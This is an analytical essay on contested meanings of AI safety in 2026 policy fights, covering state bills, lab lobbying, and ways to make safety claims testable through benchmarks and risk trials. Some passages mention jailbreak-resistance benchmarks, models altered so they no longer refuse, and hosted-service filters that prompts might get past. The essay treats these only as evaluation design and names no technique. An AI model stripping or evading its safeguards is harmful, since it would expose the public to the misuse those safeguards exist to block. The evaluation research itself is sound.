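On 24 July, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section that would require the leading AI labs to undergo independent reviews at least every 120 days. Evaluators would look for catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. Anthropic called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Anthropic had earlier endorsed a version with tests every six months and power for the attorney general to sue, as Axios reported, while OpenAI endorsed a bill with neither. Google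 also opposed the Senate's text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Ryan quotes Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI. Fowler compared Illinois's audits to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay cybersecurity models that defenders need. Reviews every 120 days would take up staff time. But the state could not block a model over a bad result, so any further delay would come from the company's own reaction to the findings or their publication.

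Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the company's broader case on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He asks states to copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard, and argues that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. That is a reasonable objection to a state laboratory that tests models for bioweapons, but it applies less well to Massachusetts, where the developers would hire the evaluators themselves, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

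Lehane also writes that OpenAI's approach is the one that "truly prioritizes safety", and dismisses the alternative as "virtue signaling". Stevenson listed "true" among the signs of a persuasive definition. Here the word attaches people's approval of safety to uniformity between states. Uniform rules may help, for instance by freeing staff for safety work, but state laws could be uniform and still weak.

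Several things could explain the disagreement. Anthropic already planned regular risk reports, so the rule might be less of a burden for it than for OpenAI, and a company can profit from a rule that burdens its rivals more. Supporting the rule also fits Anthropic's marketing of itself as the careful lab. Or its leaders may think the tests are needed. The disagreement at least shows that companies selling closed models can take different positions on testing them.

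The AI provisions may fail even if OpenAI does not win the argument. The Massachusetts House passed its own version of the bill without them, and by 3 December the two chambers had still not agreed on a text. The bill dies unless they agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

#### Pacing the Frontier

According to Willison, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for international tools to slow AI development, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Employees of companies that are about to sell shares would seem to have strong reasons to want faster growth.

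Whether a slowdown would hurt the leading labs depends on which labs it applies to. Open models trail the best closed ones by months. If only the leaders slowed down, their competitors would soon catch up, and customers would have less reason to pay for Claude or GPT. If everyone slowed down, the leaders would keep their lead. Sacks had this second arrangement in mind when he spoke of a cartel, and the petition's international tools could help bring it about.

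The petition does not disprove a commercial motive, but it counts against the idea that the warnings come only from lobbyists, since more than a thousand people who build these systems signed it. They gave up little by signing, however, because they asked for the tools for a slowdown and not for the slowdown itself.

### Sam Altman on licensing, 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. He thought the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for licensing, and he did not want to burden small companies or open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, opposed a new agency and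 preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

Cruz's question was loaded, and someone can support licensing only the most dangerous models while rejecting broad European rules. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman no longer argued for one.

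A change in the evidence does not explain Altman's move away from licensing, because the case for a licence had become stronger by something close to his own threshold. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the safety report on its deep research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

In 2023 OpenAI led the field, and a licensing requirement would have slowed its followers more than itself. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model. An American licensing requirement could have held up OpenAI but would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing weights. Commercial interest can therefore explain both testimonies, but only if the explanation includes foreign rivals. Without that addition, a simple theory of capture suggests that OpenAI should have wanted licensing more than ever in 2025.

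In 2023 the Senate was looking for ways to control AI, but in 2025 its Commerce Committee was holding a hearing about winning a race with China. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay by an investment firm, argued that companies had adjusted to the prospect of Trump's return. It also rejects the theory of regulatory capture, because large companies opposed or weakened SB 1047 even though the bill would have hurt their open-source competitors. That is evidence against only a crude version of the theory, because the bill would have burdened the large companies too, and the essay itself grants that a company that still has to raise money does not welcome a rule that hurts everyone.

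Politics and business interest both explain the shift better than evidence does, but the two hearings are not enough to tell which was responsible. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little, because Anthropic had much the same business and moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it opposed enforcement before harm had occurred, and in 2026 it proposed a power to block releases. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint then went part of the way back, with mandatory federal tests but no power to block releases. Neither the political climate nor the sale of closed models can explain both companies' paths, so their leaders' beliefs may also have mattered.

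### A demand from groups that sell no models

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. None of the organisations develops AI models to sell.

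They write that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They ask the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also want mandatory independent audits, more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

The signatories define safety mainly by who judges it. A model would be safe enough if it met a government standard, and a company's own framework would count for little. They do not say how much risk is acceptable or what to compare it with, and they do not mention open weights. They assume the government would write its standards to protect the public, though the Commerce Department has also told its testing office to promote American technology.

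These groups do not sell models, but they depend on donors and compete for attention, so they are not necessarily neutral. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had already complained in 2025 of an "AI safety industrial complex". Their list is still useful for comparison because two of its demands, government standards and freedom for states to regulate, would restrict both open and closed developers.

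A month later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

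Encode and the Secure AI Project had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts and had signed the September letter. The draft conflicted with that letter on state laws. As with the scrubbers, allies who agreed on a rule's purpose could still disagree about its details.

The draft was also weaker than Amodei's June call for governments to stop dangerous releases. Of the options in its June framework, Anthropic had chosen one that would restrict it less. It had reasons besides profit, since export controls had just taken its models offline without a court's approval and a mild bill may have had a better chance in Congress.

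Sacks's accusation does not fit the draft well, because the draft made it hard for the government to block a model, whether open or closed. A company that wanted the state to remove its open competitors would have made blocking easy. The override of state laws would mostly have relieved the largest developers, including Anthropic. After the protests, Anthropic called this part of the text "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

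## How researchers can keep the terms exact

Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill because the wording was not precise enough. Most sentences about AI safety in the July dispute are also imprecise, and researchers can use the six questions to fix them. They answer the questions one at a time until the sentence makes a claim that evidence could contradict.

### The letter's claim about openness

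In the letter that Microsoft published, the signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". No evidence could refute this as it stands. "May" allows for the opposite, and "one of the most important" ranks openness against rivals that the letter does not list. Five changes make it testable:

1. Choose safety or security. The signatories' main example is attacks on computer networks, so the claim becomes one about protecting the public from break-ins.
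2. Say who could be harmed, for instance hospitals and firms with fewer than 500 employees.
3. Replace "openness" with an act and a system: a developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.
4. Spell out the path. Defenders who download the model find and repair weak points before attackers with the same file can exploit them.
5. Name the alternative, which here is the same model behind a hosted service with special access for vetted defenders.

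The sentence then reads: "If a developer publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3, hospitals and small firms will suffer fewer break-ins over the next year than if the developer had offered the model only as a hosted service with special access for vetted defenders." The signatories might prefer other details, but they would have to specify them.

Nobody can observe the same year with and without the release, so researchers have to gather evidence on separate parts of the path. One part is who would have obtained a similar model anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get one. In Commey's baseline example, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, by theft, distillation or a foreign release, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After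 one year without a release, about 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing the weights would raise access by 39 percentage points among the attackers and 50 among the defenders.

That favours the letter, but a petty criminal with no other source gains the full 100 points. The answer depends on how many such criminals there are and how much damage they do. Commey chose the inputs for illustration and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time defenders need to turn access into working protection.

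*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven AI systems were better at attacking or repairing five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions. Repair scores were higher for two of the five, and attack scores were higher for three. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 0.52 for attack and 0.13 for repair, and GLM-5.3, also open-weight, scored 0.59 and 0.32. Anthropic's closed Opus 5 also scored higher on attack, whereas OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on repair.

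These scores are a poor sign for the path in the fourth change, but they do not refute the claim, because attack and repair tasks have different standards of success and the models worked alone instead of helping people. The rewritten claim would fail if hospitals with the downloaded model repaired their systems no faster than hospitals with special hosted access, or if newly equipped criminals caused more break-ins than the defenders prevented.

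### Amodei's claim about higher risk

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models". He names the harms (cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems) and gives reasons, so his sentence needs less clarification than the letter's. But "potentially" has the same effect as "may", and "open-weights models" is too broad, because he also calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found the statement ambiguous on this point, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and his praise might then not cover any leading open model.

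The three harms need separate claims because each requires different evidence. For biology, the claim could be that if a model with its refusals removed can guide a novice through the main steps of growing a pathogen, more novices will complete those steps when its developer publishes the weights than when it offers the model through a monitored service.

A government testing institute could check Amodei's claim with three groups of volunteers who attempt harmless versions of the steps. The first group would have a search engine and existing open models. The second would have the new model through its hosted service, with its filters, and the third would have a copy of the new model altered so that it no longer refuses. If Amodei is right, the third group will do best.

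If people using the open version did no better than people using the hosted service, Amodei's claim that the open version is riskier than the closed one would be false for this model, perhaps because users of the hosted service could get past its filters with the right prompts. If they did no better than people with older models, the marginal risk of the release would be close to zero, but Amodei's claim could still be true. The institute should report the two comparisons separately.

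The trial has two opposite biases. It understates the value of monitoring, because volunteers using the hosted service need not fear that the company will close their account or call the police. It also overstates the danger of published weights, because it gives people a model without refusals when, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves. A trial of a few weeks also cannot test Amodei's point that nobody can withdraw published weights. To address that point, the claim needs to specify a period, such as five years, and include an estimate of how long the model would stay useful to an attacker.

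### Working rules

A writer should use either "safety" or "security" for a given thing, not both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but that someone could hack remotely. The car's accident record is evidence of its safety but not of its security. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* quoted the letter's claim without the words "and security", so it presented an argument drawn mostly from network defence as a claim about AI safety. A writer who means both should make two claims and give evidence for each.

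A comparison needs a named baseline and a date. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A comparison with "the best closed models" can therefore be out of date within a few months. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers for this problem and examines whether a published result for an old model such as GPT-3.5 is any evidence of what AI can do now.

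Writers should also justify their choice of baseline. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A hospital manager who compares software with nurses needs to address this objection.

Researchers should separate claims about harm from proposed remedies. They can check by asking whether a reasonable person could accept the claim and reject the remedy. Amodei, for example, accepts that open weights may be riskier but rejects a ban. The sentence "dangerous open models must be banned" merges the claim with the remedy, so evidence of danger looks like evidence that a ban would work.

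Access to a model comes in degrees that the words "open" and "closed" don't capture. Zhang describes a spectrum from models reserved for a company's own staff, through hosted services, to full release of weights, data and code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, so the label "open-weight" alone is a weak guide to risk. Users may also lack the hardware to run a published model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when a given kind of user could run it.

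Companies should report tests before and after they apply safeguards, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Each combination of results calls for a different decision:

| | With safeguards, it reliably refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, it lacks dangerous abilities | Probably safe to host or publish | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
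| Without safeguards, it has dangerous abilities | May be safe to host with restrictions, but not to publish | Not ready for any release |

A company with a model in the lower left cell can cite accurate figures on its refusals and call it safe, while a critic can cite equally accurate figures on its abilities and call it dangerous. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both. OpenAI published both for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on, and Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused.

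Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they have no earlier version without safeguards and must build one for the test. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests after malicious fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues do.

Researchers should also disclose their funding, their employer and any shares they hold. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) disclose most of this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Three of the eleven authors work at Microsoft Research, the lead author was an intern there, and another has funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Readers who know this can look harder at the choice of models and tests and still use the team's published data.

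### Safetywashing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that a company can follow every rule about wording and still mislead if its safety benchmark measures something other than safety. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

The researchers gave 26 chat models ability tests in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They calculated a single ability score for each model, and these scores explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models with higher ability scores also did better on safety benchmarks, all scored so that a higher number meant safer.

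| Benchmark | What it is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people could supervise very capable models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgment in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks that get past refusals | −31% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

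For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely, so a company could improve its score on them by training a bigger model and report the result as safety work. On the tests with negative correlations, greater ability went with less safety.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why safetywashing happens. People assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants.

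A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths does less harm of that kind, whatever caused the improvement. The mistake is to credit the improvement to safety work. Ren and colleagues also conclude that the theoretical tradition in alignment research is counterproductive, but correlations between test scores cannot show that.

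In a later study, Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently. The accuracy score of BBQ, often the only bias test in recent commercial releases, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether a tendency to decline harmful requests exists as a single trait.

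Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The program would score 0.5, the same as chance, on a measure that gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records.

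Even a valid test may say little about harm in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly on the share of answers that passed or failed. They suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make such requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 85 per cent of those for sexual content. But requests for sexual content are over a hundred times as common, so it would answer one about self-harm in roughly every 90,000 user queries and one for sexual content in every 110. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, but its own inputs give this one.)

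### A study that could detect a shift

Existing studies of company texts do not show whether a company changed what it meant by "safety" when its business changed. OpenAI would be a good case to study because it sold mainly closed models until August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss.

Researchers could collect the company's policy filings, testimony and policy articles from the two years before the release and the year after, leaving out the six months just before it, when the company may already have been preparing its arguments. They would compare filings with filings and articles with articles, since companies write differently for different readers. Anthropic, which sold only closed models throughout, would serve as a comparison.

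Researchers would extract every passage about safety, security or risk from each document, then remove dates and the names of companies, products and people. Two readers would code the shuffled passages without knowing who wrote them or when. For each passage, the readers would record the answers to the six questions, whether it cites new evidence, and whether its definition could count the author's own product as unsafe. They would then guess who wrote it. If they guessed right much more often than chance, removing the names and dates had not hidden the author well enough.

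Heldt and colleagues took similar precautions when they had a language model sort 209 software flaws by type. They withheld which attacks had succeeded and allowed the model to leave cases unresolved. When two AI reviewers annotated the same records of repair attempts, they agreed on 85 of 104 decisions. Heldt and colleagues warn that two readers who agree may have made the same mistake. For company documents, the readers should be people, because a language model may have been trained on the original texts.

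The researchers would publish their prediction before coding any passages. If the meaning of AI safety changes with a company's business interests, then after the release OpenAI should less often describe the loss of control over published weights as a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of its passages that do so falls from 30 to 12 per cent, while Anthropic's falls from 40 to 34. Both companies experienced the same elections and news, so the extra 12-point fall would need another explanation.

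A shift would still not prove a commercial motive. OpenAI may have published weights because it had already come to think the danger smaller, and passages that cite new evidence would support that reading. One company is also a weak basis for a general conclusion. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests in seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. Researchers would need to repeat the study with other companies, such as Meta, which became more cautious about open releases in 2025 and then returned to them.

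### The limits of precision

Exact claims exclude some harms. The rewritten sentence about break-ins, for example, does not cover a job applicant rejected by biased software, and people who insist on countable harms will tend to neglect those that are hard to count. Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of safety benchmarks test only risks their designers had defined in advance, and that only 34 per cent include a statement of their blind spots. Listing the excluded harms would help readers but would not protect anyone from those harms.

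A precise claim can also serve an advocate. A company may truthfully say that its model helped a firm read attack logs faster, and let legislators conclude that the model is safe. The legislators then have to ask whether the narrow claim supports the law the company wants.

No one can settle a contested word by decree, either. President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", and they now use both that term and the old one. Researchers have less authority than a president, and if Gallie was right about contested concepts, a single official meaning of "safety" would suppress a useful argument. The working rules only require a writer to fix the meaning within one text.

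Desai and colleagues point out that safety tests may agree only weakly because safety itself has several distinct parts. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that need not go together, and is still useful. If AI safety is like that, writers would do better to report the parts under plain names, such as "refusal of dangerous requests" or "protection against break-ins", than to choose one part and call it safety.

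The people who apply the rules have interests too. Researchers at AI labs work for companies whose value depends on what governments do about AI. Academics compete for grants, and *Safetywashing* has several authors who work at the Center for AI Safety, which later criticised the July letter. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most of the people who know the subject. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly saw only the finished product, so the exclusion would also remove nearly everyone who can test a model without its safeguards.

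Disclosure helps readers decide what to check, but they also need access to the evidence. Heldt and colleagues withheld their attack code because some of the flaws had not yet been fixed, but released anonymised results and the scripts that produce their tables. A sceptic at a rival company can use these to redo the calculations, but has to request controlled access to repeat the attacks.
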